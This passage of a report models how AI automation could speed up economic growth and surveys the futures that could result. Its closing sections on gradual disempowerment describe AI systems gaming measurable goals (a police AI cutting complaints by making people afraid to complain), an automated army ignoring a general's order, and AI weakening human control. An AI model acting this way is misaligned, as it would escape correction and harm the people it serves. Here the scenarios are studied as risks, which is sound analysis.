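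The 19 per cent is still too low as a forecast, because the formula holds U fixed, which assumes that the people who used to do the perfected tasks stay idle. If all of them, and their equipment, moved to the remaining tasks and did them as well as those already there, U would rise by a factor of 1/(1 − s). Perfecting a third of output would then raise output by 78 per cent instead of 19, and perfecting 95 per cent would raise it about 72-fold instead of 3.6-fold. Accountants need time to retrain as electricians, so the actual gain is probably nearer the lower figures over ten years and nearer the higher ones over forty.

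Weak links also affect who earns the money. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists. There are now more radiologists, with higher pay, as Jones notes in slides for *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026). This is because reading scans is only part of the job, and better machines make the other parts more valuable. This protection ends when machines can do the whole job. Trammell and Korinek conclude that if AI automated essentially all work, wages could rise or fall, since workers would receive a rapidly shrinking share of rapidly growing output.

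### A chatbot's history of automation

These calculations treat automation as a single event. To turn them into a forecast, Jones and Tonetti needed to know how fast machines have taken over tasks in the past, but no statistical office tracks this.

In their model, a firm gives a task to a machine as soon as the machine is cheaper. At that moment the two cost the same, so the switch itself adds nothing to productivity. The gain comes afterwards, because machines improve faster than people. If a worker and a machine both cost $20 an hour for the same output, and the machine's cost falls by 3.6 per cent a year, the task costs less than $10 twenty years later. The growth of productivity is then

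growth on all tasks + capital's share × (machines' improvement − people's improvement)

The first term covers people getting better and everything else that affects all tasks equally. For American business since 1950, Jones and Tonetti estimate this term at −0.1 per cent and the difference in the brackets at 3.6 percentage points. With capital's share at 0.35, the total is about 1.2 per cent a year, which matches the official figures. Nearly all the growth came from moving tasks to machines that kept improving. They calculate that if firms had automated no new tasks after 1950, but existing machines had still improved as they did, 87 per cent of productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened.

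The estimate depends on the share of tasks that machines did in each decade. Jones and Tonetti got these shares from OpenAI's Deep Research, a chatbot that searches the web and writes reports. For each industry, it listed 100 to 150 essential tasks that already existed in 1950 and that people could in principle do. It then estimated how far firms had automated each task at ten-year intervals. For business as a whole, the automated share rose from 33 per cent in 1950 to 55 per cent in 1975, 72 per cent in 2000 and 81 per cent in 2023. Firms therefore automated about 1.7 per cent of the remaining tasks each year. In the computer industry the rate was around 4 per cent.

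Jones and Tonetti call this measurement "heroic", and the results depend heavily on it. If the true rate of automation were half the chatbot's estimate, the lower limit on machines' advantage over people would fall from 3.6 percentage points to 0.1, and most of the historical finding would disappear. They plan to repeat the measurement many times to see how much the answers vary. This would reveal random error, but not a consistent bias toward counting tasks as automated when a person still works alongside the machine.

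### Two futures with the same weak links

Jones and Tonetti add a feedback loop to their analysis of the future. Society spends part of its output on research, which produces ideas that improve machines. Better machines take over more tasks, which raises output and funds more research. Because research uses the same goods and services as everything else, automating production automates research too.

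The 29 March 2026 version of the paper simulates the loop at two speeds. In the first simulation, AI continues the past pattern of American business, and growth rises from 2 per cent a year to 2.5 per cent by 2075. Average income in 2060 is only 13 per cent higher than it would have been without any acceleration. In the second, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they did in the computer industry. Growth starts at 4.2 per cent, passes 6 per cent by 2030 and approaches 10 per cent by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. If 3 per cent of tasks do, growth eventually falls to 0.5 per cent, the rate at which people get better at those tasks, but the paths with and without such tasks look alike for decades before that.

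The numbers in Jones's simulations are still changing. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, quotes an earlier version in which AI made output in 2040 4 per cent higher. By May, Jones had raised the peak growth rate marked on the fast simulation's chart from 9.6 to 13 per cent. On the slow simulation's chart, the rates marked after the initial 2 per cent each rose by only a tenth of a percentage point. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026) dates the 13 per cent to 2040 and gives σ as 0.2 in the later version, down from 0.3. A lower σ means stronger weak links, which alone should have slowed growth, so something else in the model must have changed as well.

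A single number, Φ, determines whether the loop explodes. In the case where people's share of tasks shrinks towards zero but never reaches it,

Φ = λ/(1 − φ) × (θℓ + s*/(1 − s*) × θk)

The first part is the return to research, which is how much the stock of ideas eventually grows when research effort rises by 1 per cent. Here λ is the effect of extra effort and φ is the effect of existing ideas on finding new ones. Jones and Tonetti set λ to 1 and φ to −2, which makes the return one-third. θℓ and θk measure how strongly ideas improve people and machines, respectively. Capital's long-run share of income, s*, is a little over 36 per cent, so s*/(1 − s*) is about 0.57. In the slow simulation, θℓ is 0.5 and θk is 4.13, so Φ is (0.5 + 0.57 × 4.13)/3, or 0.95. In the fast simulation, θk is 9.96 and Φ is 2.06.

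Growth explodes when Φ is above 1. When Φ is below 1, growth settles at Φn/(1 − Φ), where n is the population growth rate. In the slow simulation, Φ is 0.95 and n is 1 per cent, so growth approaches 19 per cent a year, although this takes centuries. Most people would call even this cautious case a singularity, but it assumes that population grows by 1 per cent a year indefinitely, which is unlikely given falling birth rates. If population stops growing, the formula gives a long-run growth rate of zero.

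### The explosion condition

In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) divide research into sectors that benefit from one another's advances. For instance, better software speeds up chip design, and better chips speed up software research. They call this the technological feedback loop. In a second, economic loop, higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas.

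A small model of the same kind shows how the condition works. Its numbers are illustrative and simpler than the paper's. Suppose machines do a share f of the work in every sector, including ordinary production, and the number of people stays constant. The machines' capacity is the product of software quality, the computing power a dollar buys, and the dollars spent, which rise with output. For now, σ is 1. If capacity rises by 1 per cent, research effort in each sector rises by f per cent, and three things follow.

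- Software improves by r₁ × f per cent, where r₁ is the return to software research.
- Computing power per dollar improves by r₂ × f per cent, where r₂ is the return to hardware research.
- Output rises by about 1.5 × f per cent. Other research adds f/3, using Jones and Tonetti's return of one-third. Automated work in production adds 2f/3, because labour is two-thirds of costs. The extra output then pays for more capital, which multiplies the total by 1.5.

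The original 1 per cent has produced a further f × (r₁ + r₂ + 1.5) per cent. If that is more than 1, every round of improvement causes a larger one. The explosion condition is therefore

f > 1/(r₁ + r₂ + 1.5)

Hardware has unusually high returns. A 2020 study by Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues found that the number of transistors on a chip grew about 35 per cent a year while research effort grew about 7 per cent, which makes r₂ about 5. The return for software is much less certain. If it is 1.2, the sum is 7.7 and the threshold is 13 per cent.

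Uncertainty about software changes this threshold only a little, because most of the feedback comes from chips. The threshold would be 14 per cent if r₁ were 0.5 and 10.5 per cent if r₁ were 3.

In the small model, f covers only work done by machines that improve with software and computing. Jones and Tonetti's finding that machines already do 81 per cent of business tasks therefore doesn't show that the world has passed 13 per cent, because their count includes lathes and conveyor belts, which don't improve with better algorithms. Anthropic's index of AI-led research, at 26 per cent in August, is closer to what f measures, but it describes one company in one sector. Drug trials, chip factories and building sites would also have to pass 13 per cent.

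In the simulation that reaches a singularity within six years, AI does all software research and 5 per cent of the work in other sectors. In the small model, if only software research is automated, growth explodes only if r₁ is above 1, and nobody knows whether it is. Automating 5 per cent of the work elsewhere, including chip design and manufacturing, contributes 0.05 × 6.5, or 0.325, so r₁ only has to exceed 0.675.

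The six years start once AI does all software research, not today. OpenAI's agents still fail at many of the research tasks people give them, and those tasks, along with the ones nobody delegates, are the weak links of software research.

### How fast is fast enough?

Davidson and colleagues conclude that bottlenecks do not overturn their result "if task automation advances sufficiently fast". Their disagreement with Jones and Tonetti is mostly about that condition.

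When σ is below 1, the strength of the feedback depends on the automated tasks' share of costs rather than on their number. Suppose machines do half the tasks in research and account for half the cost, and σ is 0.3. If the machines' output doubles while people do the same work as before, the machines' share of the cost falls to 17 per cent. If their output rises tenfold, their share falls to 0.5 per cent. Further improvement in the machines then barely helps research, and the feedback nearly stops.

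For growth to continue, machines have to take over more tasks. If all tasks are equally hard, the ratio of automated tasks to human ones must rise by a factor equal to the growth in capacity raised to the power 1 − σ. With σ at 0.3, each tenfold increase in capacity requires a fivefold rise in that ratio, so an automated share that starts at 50 per cent has to rise to 83, then 96, then 99. If capacity grew tenfold every three years, machines would eventually have to take over about two-fifths of the remaining human tasks every year. Historically they have taken over 1.7 per cent a year, and at that rate the human share takes 95 years to fall fivefold. Even at the computer industry's rate of 4 per cent, it takes 40 years.

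If automation continues at about its past speed, Jones and Tonetti are right that the weak links will hold growth back for a very long time. If one general system can learn most of the remaining tasks within a few years, the low σ of those tasks will delay the explosion only briefly. Past automation gives little guidance here because earlier machines did one job each, so inventing the combine harvester, for example, did not help automate typing.

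The two models also differ in their returns to research. Jones and Tonetti use one-third for ideas in general, a reasonable average for an economy in which research effort has had to grow much faster than productivity. Davidson and colleagues can give each sector its own return. If software and hardware research in the small model also had returns of one-third, the threshold for f would be 46 per cent instead of 13 per cent. However, a high return in one sector helps less if the economy has little need for what that sector makes. Computing has already become about 100 million times cheaper without speeding up growth. Davidson and colleagues' argument depends on computing being different this time because it can now do the research itself.

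### Research that has to wait its turn

Returns to research may fall when research effort grows very quickly. Forecasters usually infer the strength of the feedback loop from history. They conclude that returns are high enough for an explosion once AI does the research if the quality of algorithms has grown faster than the resources that went into improving them. The economist Philip Trammell questions this inference in Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*.

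Some research steps can happen side by side, but others have to wait for earlier results. Suppose a project would take one person 100 weeks, including 10 weeks of steps that can't be split among people. Two people would finish in 55 weeks, almost twice as fast. A hundred people would take just under 11 weeks, two hundred would take about 10.5, and even a million would need slightly more than 10. If past research teams grew only from one person to two, a forecast based on their records would assume that doubling the staff nearly doubles the speed, and would greatly overestimate how fast a laboratory with a million AI researchers could work.

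AI could shorten some of the steps that must happen in sequence. A model could read and reason fifty times as fast as a person, and one with better judgment would need fewer experiments. But faster reasoning doesn't shorten a two-month training run on the same chips, and researchers often need the result before they can decide what to try next. METR's evaluators found no obvious bottleneck at Anthropic for the coming year, but they were considering a doubling of the pace rather than a thousandfold increase. Such limits would matter little now and a great deal later, so they would probably stretch a six-month explosion to ten years rather than prevent it.

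### Weak links that are not people

People who expect faster growth mostly accept that weak links exist. Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30 per cent by 2040 and attributes the disagreement to when robots will be able to do general work as well as a typical person. Jones and Tonetti's slower simulation implies that this happens in the 2040s or later, while Bayesian Investor expects it around 2030. Once such robots exist, no essential task needs a person, so σ no longer protects human labour. Energy and materials would become the weak links, but output could grow very large before reaching those limits.

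The two sides disagree even about particular jobs. Jones and Tonetti expect that for at least several more decades people will still calm patients with dementia at night, rewire old buildings, run kindergartens, negotiate delicate deals and play professional sport. Bayesian Investor predicts that by about 2030 AI will outperform people at whichever of these jobs the economy needs in order to grow. The weakest step in this prediction is extending the trend in METR's time horizons from computer work to physical work, which can demand high reliability. A robot that drops one plate in fifty, for example, is no use in a restaurant. Jones points out that self-driving cars have taken more than twenty years to develop since the US government's 2005 desert race for robot vehicles. But most of the data behind Jones and Tonetti's estimates end between 2017 and 2023, so they could hardly show a recent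 change in the speed of automation.

Bayesian Investor's qualification about what the economy needs is important because a factory that makes robots does not need a kindergarten, even though parents may always want a human teacher for a four-year-old. If machines can mine, build and repair everything that goes into more machines, that part of the economy can grow explosively while schools and care homes stay as they are. National statistics would be a poor measure of such an economy. Automated research would speed up this growth, but Trammell and Korinek find that it might not be enough to cause it.

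Machines that build machines also don't have to be smarter than people. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* argues that some feedback loops could speed up social change by ten or even a hundred times without superintelligence, over five to 20 years rather than a few months. Twenty years would fit within a gradual transition. Jones and Tonetti regard their two simulations as extremes and expect a mixture of them. The illustration of 2030 to 2070, with growth of 6 per cent in the 2040s and 13 per cent in the 2060s, falls between the two.

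Jones argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that weak links delay the benefits of AI more than its dangers, because almost every link has to get stronger before the economy grows much faster, while breaking one link can do serious damage.

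## How can the whole transition be simulated?

Each model so far covers one piece of the transition, such as the spread of a technology or the effect of weak links. A full simulation joins three pieces in a loop. Computing power and research determine which tasks AI can do. Prices, laws and habits determine how many of those tasks companies give to AI. The extra output pays for more chips and research, so AI can do more the following year.

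An error in one part of a simulation spreads to the others. If simulated companies adopt AI five years too early, the money for the next generation of chips also comes too early, and so does everything those chips make possible. Partly for this reason, simulations of the same technology produce very different results. The world economy grows by 23 per cent a year in 2027 in one simulation on its standard settings, while American growth is only 2.4 per cent in 2030 in the most cautious scenario of another.

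### From computing power to a world economy

Tom Davidson's compute-centric model of 2023 is now mainly of historical interest, but later simulations kept much of its structure. Its central quantity is effective compute, the computing power used to train an AI multiplied by the efficiency of the software. Halving the computing power an algorithm needs for the same result therefore counts the same as doubling the number of chips. Davidson used comparisons with the human brain to estimate how much effective compute it would take to train an AI that could do every task, and how much less would be enough for 20 per cent of tasks. In the model, as effective compute rises from the lower level to the higher one, AI takes over more of the research on software and hardware, so effective compute grows faster.

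According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Davidson's own settings gave human-level AI in 2040. Chips and algorithms then improved faster than Davidson had expected, and with newer data the same equations give the late 2020s or early 2030s, about a decade earlier. Davidson did not claim that his model accurately described the period after AI has taken over all AI research, which matters most for a singularity.

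Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) connects effective compute to a model of the whole world economy. Let C be effective compute, T the amount at which AI can do every task, and Δ the distance, in powers of ten, between the start of serious automation and its completion. The automated share of tasks stays at its present level, f₀, until C reaches T/10^Δ. From there it follows

f = f₀ + (1 − f₀) × log₁₀(C × 10^Δ/T)/Δ

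until it reaches 1. For example, if f₀ is 10 per cent and Δ is 4, each tenfold increase in effective compute automates another 22.5 per cent of tasks. If Δ is 9, each tenfold increase automates only 10 per cent. Nobody knows Δ, so users of the model can choose it.

Some computing power trains AI, and the rest runs "digital workers" that do the automated tasks. People do the other tasks. An imaginary planner for the whole economy decides how much output to consume and how much to invest in chips, hardware research, software research and ordinary capital. The planner wants to make consumption as valuable as possible over time, so it invests in AI whenever the future gains are worth more than the consumption it gives up. Building too much at once costs extra, so the planner invests more slowly than it otherwise would. These investment decisions complete the loop, since a richer economy can afford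 more AI.

In the simulations reported in *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025), growth can pass 20 per cent a year when AI can do only 30 per cent of tasks, but passing 30 per cent a year requires automating 50 to 70 per cent of tasks. The standard settings include weak links, with an elasticity of substitution of about 0.6, but these slow growth much less than Potlogea and Ho expected. They then added three more assumptions that slow growth: AI companies capture only part of the value of their research, investors are unsure how far automation can go, and workers who lose a task never move to another. With all three, growth still reaches 12 per cent a year when AI can do 40 per cent of tasks.

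Potlogea and Ho think the 23 per cent for 2027 is extremely unlikely. The model does even worse for 2025, when its planner would have invested $25 trillion in AI, about a quarter of world output and many times what the world actually spent. Adding the brakes on research and investors reduces the ideal investment to about 15 per cent of world output, still far above actual spending. They take this gap partly as a sign that the world invests too little in AI, but accept that investors may see something the model leaves out.

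Slow adoption could explain why the planner in *GATE* invests far more than real companies do. The model includes no delay for companies to reorganise, and it treats physical work like any other task, with no separate obstacle for robotics. Its planner can therefore put AI to work as soon as it is capable enough, while a real company's customers might take fifteen years to use it properly. The model also omits progress in technologies other than AI, which makes its projected growth too slow.

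The planner also never has to consider that AI might cause human extinction, so an investment of $25 trillion is ideal only if that risk is ruled out. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) compares economic outcomes with the risk included. It finds that a planner would pay a great deal to avoid even a small chance of extinction, and might decide against developing the most advanced AI if that chance could not be reduced to zero.

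### Inside the leading AI company

The AI Futures Project simulates AI capability in much more detail but leaves out most of the wider economy. Its model follows the leading AI company through three stages. First, AI learns to do all of the company's coding. Next, it gains the research taste of the best human researchers, meaning their skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. Finally, AI does all the research and improves itself until it reaches superintelligence or runs into limits. The main inputs are computing power, the number of human researchers, and a measure of current AI ability such as METR's time horizon.

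The speed of the third stage depends heavily on whether better research taste makes the next improvement come faster. Suppose the first doubling of research speed takes six months. If each doubling takes 0.7 times as long as the last, ten doublings take 19 months and infinitely many would take 20. If each takes 1.2 times as long, ten doublings take 13 years. The AI Futures Project used a ratio of 0.7 in an earlier model. In the December 2025 model, the median ratio was about 1.2 when neither chips nor coding improved, but the doublings got shorter in 38 per cent of simulations.

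More chips speed this up. With the settings of Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters behind the model, superintelligence had a 26 per cent chance of arriving within a year of fully automated coding and a 43 per cent chance of arriving within three years. Lifland then raised these to 30 and 60 per cent, mostly because the model leaves out how AI could speed up hardware research, chip production and the rest of the economy. This omission weakens the model's support for a gradual transition, because the missing feedback would have had the most time to speed up the slowest runs. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project changed the model so that software improvements take effect only after a training run, which makes very fast takeoffs less likely.

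METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) reduces the same problem to one main equation:

dS/dt = (L/(1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

S is the efficiency of AI software, L is the number of human researchers, C is computing power, and f is the share of AI research that machines can do. The exponent β measures how quickly further progress gets harder. People work only on the tasks that machines cannot do, so when f is 99 per cent, each remaining task has 100 times as many people on it. But in METR's ranges α is between about 0.1 and 0.35, and if it is 0.2, having 100 times as many people on each task produces only 2.5 times as much research.

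Even so, the median simulation reaches 99 per cent automation in 2032, and most simulations have between 300 and 3,000 times as much research output by 2035. Growth in computing power contributes more to this than growth in labour. But the growth in computing power is an input to METR's model, set at 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and slower afterwards. Simulating research alone cannot show whether the economy would produce the money to pay for those chips.

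METR also assumes that software efficiency was growing fivefold a year in January 2026. Together with the extra chips, effective compute then grows thirteenfold a year. At that rate, a gap of four powers of ten in Epoch AI's formula takes less than four years to cross, and a gap of nine powers takes about eight years. For the transition to last several decades, either this growth has to slow a lot or adoption has to lag far behind what AI can do.

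### The American economy to 2030

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) starts from adoption. The collaboration is useful because Anton Korinek helped build the model of explosive growth by Davidson and colleagues, and Charles Jones is a leading defender of the weak-links view. Their simulation, written for the Anthropic Institute, covers only the United States and stops in 2030.

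AI's reach and its adoption each follow an S-curve. In mid-2026, AI affects 14 per cent of the tasks people do (its reach), and companies use it for about 10 per cent of the work in those tasks (its adoption). Three scenarios start from these figures and differ in their assumptions about 2030. Korinek and colleagues do not assign probabilities to the scenarios.

| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
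|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI affects | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Fall in the cost of work done with AI | 26% | 36% | 55% |
| Output compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Growth in the year to 2030 | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour's share of income | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

In the substantial scenario, companies use AI for 0.30 × 0.40, or 12 per cent, of the tasks people do. AI lowers the cost of these tasks by 0.45 in logarithms, and labour earns 60 per cent of income, so productivity rises by about 0.6 × 0.12 × 0.45, or 3 per cent. Most of the remaining gain in output comes from investment, because AI makes capital more profitable and the capital stock grows by an extra 14 per cent.

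Growth of 15.4 per cent is faster than growth in the 2060s in this report's opening illustration, but the model cannot produce a singularity. Output funds research, and research makes people more productive at everything they do, but new ideas never automate another task or improve AI, because the user sets both kinds of progress in advance. Research also takes effect slowly. In the extreme scenario, the stock of ideas in 2030 is only 0.6 per cent larger than it would have been without AI. And AI in this model can do only cognitive work, about 62 per cent of the total, so the burst of growth has to end once all of that work is automated.

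Korinek and colleagues say their estimate of AI's effect on innovation is probably too low. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, a companion article, reports that more than one reviewer made the same criticism. Other reviewers thought the extreme scenario was more of a thought experiment, or that the modest one was already too cautious given the existing data. The model leaves out robots, political reactions, financial crises and catastrophes. Korinek and colleagues ended the scenarios in 2030 because rapid progress in robotics would matter so much after that.

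### A leader and a follower

A simulation of world-wide development needs at least two places. The following model is an illustration with invented numbers. Two regions automate their work along the same S-curve, but one is 15 years behind. In the leading region, the automated share of tasks in year t is

f = 1/(1 + e^(−0.15(t − 2045)))

This is 18 per cent in 2035, 50 per cent in 2045 and 95 per cent in 2065. Automated tasks cost nothing, and σ is 0.5. By the earlier formula for perfect automation, AI multiplies output by 1/(1 − f), which is the same as

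1 + e^(0.15(t − 2045))

In 2035, the leader's output is 1.2 times what it would have been without AI. This ratio rises to 2 in 2045 and 21 in 2065, while the follower's reaches only 3.1 in 2065. AI adds 7.5 percentage points to the leader's annual growth in 2045 and almost 15 by 2070. The addition never exceeds 15 points because nothing in the model makes automation itself speed up.

Now suppose that people must always do 5 per cent of tasks. The leader's figures become 1.2, 1.9 and 10.5. The two versions are hard to tell apart until 2045, but then diverge. Without the limit, AI's effect on the leader's output eventually settles at 9.5 times its effect on the follower's. With the limit, this ratio peaks at 3.8 in about 2062 and falls to 1.7 by 2080, because the last 5 per cent of tasks holds the leader back while the follower catches up. Whether a late start does permanent damage therefore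 depends on whether people must always do this small share of tasks.

The next table changes one assumption at a time. Each number is output as a multiple of what it would have been without AI.

| Change | Leader in 2035 | Leader in 2065 | Follower in 2065 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2 | 21 | 3.1 |
| σ is 0.3 | 1.1 | 3.7 | 1.6 |
| σ is 0.7 | 1.6 | about 1,200 | 14 |
| Rate is 0.10 a year | 1.4 | 8.4 | 2.6 |
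| Rate is 0.20 a year | 1.1 | 56 | 3.7 |
| Both regions start ten years earlier | 2.0 | 91 | 10.5 |
| Both regions start ten years later | 1.0 | 5.5 | 1.5 |
| Follower is only 5 years behind | 1.2 | 21 | 10.5 |
| 5% of tasks always need people | 1.2 | 10.5 | 2.8 |
| Displaced people move to the remaining tasks | 1.5 | 445 | 9.7 |

Under all of these changes, the leader is still well ahead in 2065, its output has at most doubled by 2035, and most of the growth comes later. But the leader's output in 2065 could be anywhere from 4 to 1,200 times as high, so the figure of 21 is not a reliable forecast.

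Changing assumptions one at a time can also hide how they interact. Assuming that 5 per cent of tasks always need people halves the leader's output in 2065 when σ is 0.5, but cuts it by only a quarter when σ is 0.3 and by four-fifths when σ is 0.7. A proper test therefore runs the model thousands of times, drawing all the inputs at random from plausible ranges for each run, and identifies which inputs best explain the differences between runs.

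The largest omission is the third part of the loop, in which output pays for more AI. Suppose that the speed of automation rises with the square root of the leader's output multiple, and that the leader still automates half its tasks by 2045. Output then becomes infinite less than twelve years later. If speed rises only with the tenth root, this takes 66 years. If 5 per cent of tasks always need people, output never passes 20 times its level without AI, however strong the feedback is. The same S-curve can lead to steady growth, a mathematical singularity or a plateau, depending on the strength of the feedback and the share of tasks that always need people. Nobody could measure either in 2035.

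The simulation also leaves out capital, trade and politics. Real automated tasks need chips, buildings and electricity. The follower might buy cheap services from the leader's machines, or its parliament might ban them. By 2065 the leader would be rich enough to overwhelm the follower in a war, and a government that foresaw this in 2045 might act before then.

### What moves the results

In the published simulations, as in the small one, some results depend much less on the assumptions than others. Korinek and colleagues reran their extreme scenario with different assumptions about how easily investors can supply more capital. Output rose by 21 to 43 per cent, but the average wage ranged from 9 per cent below its path without AI to 30 per cent above it. The model is therefore a much better guide to whether output would rise than to whether the average worker would gain. They also ran it using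 the expectations of 3,259 American adults. The median set of answers raised output by 8.6 per cent, and those of the middle half of respondents raised it by 3 to 19 per cent.

The AI Futures Project's model has 33 inputs. According to METR, changing one of them, which controls whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last, can move the date of fully automated coding from 2028 to 2049. METR's own model has eight inputs, and only two make a large difference: how quickly software progress gets harder, and how much better AI has to become to take over more of the research. The model puts 99 per cent automation after 2036 only if both are unfavourable. This makes uncertainty about the inputs less worrying, but every run still assumes that progress does not stall and that nobody deliberately slows it.

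Varying the inputs also can't reveal a mistake in the equations. When the AI Futures Project rebuilt its model in 2025, its forecast for automated coding became three to five years later, more because of the changes to the model than because of new evidence about AI. The old version had been too optimistic partly because it ignored how software progress gets harder over time. Building a second model on a different basis is a better check. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project set the threshold for automated coding in three ways, using time horizons, AI companies' revenue, and how much AI speeds up programmers. All three gave similar dates. This is encouraging, but the same few people chose the inputs for all three, and they acknowledged that their existing views might have influenced their choices.

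New evidence has since moved the forecasts the other way. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for automated coding forward from late 2029 to mid-2028. Lifland's median for the same milestone was mid-2032 at the end of 2025. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published in November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all said that a superhuman AI researcher, a harder milestone, would probably arrive in 2027 unless people substantially slowed development. They relied on METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic, but Lifland's forecast was never precise, since it moved by five years in eleven months.

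Economists usually test a model by starting it in the past and comparing its results with what happened. METR doubts that this is possible for the automation of AI research, because AI research was hardly automated before 2025. Models of it will instead be tested against data from the next few years. Korinek and colleagues' scenarios stay close together until 2027 and diverge quickly afterwards, so data on adoption and output should soon begin to rule some of them out.

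### One country, one planner or one leader

Davidson's model and Epoch AI's treat the world as a single economy, Korinek and colleagues' covers only the United States, and the AI Futures Project's follows the leading company. None of the four represents several countries, or rival developers who respond to one another, so they can help estimate how fast a transition would be but not whether it would be world-wide. They also all stop short of simulating a whole gradual transition, with slow adoption, research feedback and several decades of growth in the same run.

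A simulation with several developers could test Growiec and Prettner's argument that one AI would eventually dominate even if many projects started together. Software is easy to copy across all available hardware, so they think a small advantage in intelligence would compound. The outcome would depend largely on how quickly the other developers could copy the leader.

The simulation would also have to model government decisions instead of fixing them at the start. The AI Futures Project's forecasts now explicitly assume that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible, which leaves out regulation, export controls and war. In the two-region illustration, reducing the follower's delay from 15 years to 5 raises its output in 2065 from 3.1 to 10.5 times what it would have been without AI. The follower's government would know that another government's decision on whether to sell it advanced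 chips might determine which of those outcomes it gets.

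## What kinds of civilisation could result?

The simulations estimate how much a society would produce in 2065, but not who would decide how to use it. If output were twenty-one times what it would have been without AI, every citizen could live comfortably on dividends, a few families could own nearly everything, or most of the output could go into machines that build more machines. Writers on AI and the long-run future have described all these outcomes and several others that could follow gradual, worldwide development. A society could also pass through more than one of these outcomes.

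### A rich society that people still direct

In the most hopeful outcome, machines take over most work over several decades, and wages shrink as a share of income. People own the machines, directly or through pension funds and governments, so they receive the income that used to go to workers. They elect governments that tax the largest owners and support everyone who owns little.

Tom Davidson, who built the compute-centric model, makes the best case for this in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes from 2025. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are people. Even if AI systems did earn wages, companies could build more chips and run more copies, and competition would push an AI's pay down to the cost of its computing power, leaving it little to save. Governments could also tax machine earnings at more than 50 per cent. They could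 give everybody a sum to invest and let them spend only the returns, so that people would not depend on a yearly handout.

The sums are large but not absurd. At a return of 5 per cent, $400,000 pays $20,000 a year. Giving $400,000 to each of 340 million Americans would cost $136 trillion, about four times the country's current annual output. In an economy twenty-one times as large, it would cost about a fifth of one year's output.

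But ownership protects people only while others respect it. In Rob Wiblin's August 2025 interview, the computer scientist David Duvenaud compares future humans with the English aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. They owned the land and had the political connections, yet most of the new wealth went to other people. Kings fared worse, going from real power to being figureheads. A commenter under Davidson's notes objected that kings did not lose power gradually and peacefully. Charles I and Louis XVI were beheaded, and later British monarchs gave up their remaining powers with those examples in mind.

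This objection is a good one for kings, but most people's experience would be closer to that of the aristocrats, whose share shrank without anyone robbing them. In 2025 most Americans and Canadians had no legal way to invest in OpenAI or Anthropic. Anthropic has since gone public, but by then earlier investors had already made much of the gain.

### Gradual disempowerment

The hopeful outcome also depends on governments continuing to protect people whose work they no longer need. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues doubt that governments would do so. They think economies, states and cultures serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but mostly because these systems cannot function without human work. An army needs soldiers who will follow orders, a treasury needs taxpayers with incomes, and an ideology cannot last if it kills its followers.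 Gradual disempowerment is the slow loss of human influence as AI takes over the roles that made institutions depend on people.

The change could begin with a company that lets AI choose its suppliers and staff, and undercuts a competitor that waits for a manager to decide. Other companies copy it. Young people stop training for jobs they expect machines to do, so fewer of them could take the work back later. As wages shrink, producers give less attention to what ordinary consumers want, and governments collect more tax from machine profits than from workers. Such a government resembles that of an oil exporter, which can pay its soldiers and supporters without educating or consulting everyone else. AI also writes more of what people read and keeps more of them company, which changes what they want. AI companies spend some of their profits on lobbying and advertising, as tobacco companies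 did, and this speeds up all the other changes. All of this could happen even if every machine does what its owner asks.

The early stages could look like progress, because people could get richer even as they control a shrinking share of the economy. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. Suppose that people control 95 per cent of spending, which grows by 3 per cent a year, and AI systems control 5 per cent, which grows by 13 per cent. After forty years people are more than three times as rich, but their share of spending has fallen to 32 per cent. After sixty years they are nearly six times as rich, and their share is 7 per cent.

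In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer secure the basics. Food and homes need land and energy, which machines can use too. If rents rise by 8 per cent a year and a family's income by 3 per cent, the amount of land the family can afford halves about every fifteen years, even as films, medicine and legal advice become almost free.

Christiano's 2019 essay *What failure looks like* is a forerunner of this argument. It assumes that people never fully learn to make AI pursue what they want, so they give it measurable goals instead. A police force that tells its AI to reduce complaints may get fewer complaints because people are afraid to complain. At first people notice such problems and choose better measures. Later the systems become so complicated that people leave the corrections to AI too, and it again pursues a measurable goal. There may be no moment when everyone agrees that things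 have gone wrong. A general might one day give an order that the automated army ignores.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) summarises the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh's account of gradual AI development, which ends in collapse. In this account, AI brings manipulation, weaker security, surveillance, economic disruption and violations of rights. A society could survive any one of these, but together they weaken it until an ordinary shock sets off a chain of failures.

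Davidson's main objection to Kulveit and colleagues is that even if ordinary citizens lose power, the few dozen people who run the leading governments and AI companies could keep it. If their AI systems are truthful and do what they ask, these people can find out where events are heading and agree to change course. Davidson therefore expects either that the AI is not doing what people want, or that a small elite ends up in charge. He guesses that everyone losing power despite well-behaved AI is a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misbehaving AI. He also thinks that handing decisions to AI could be an improvement, because people are often selfish and incompetent.

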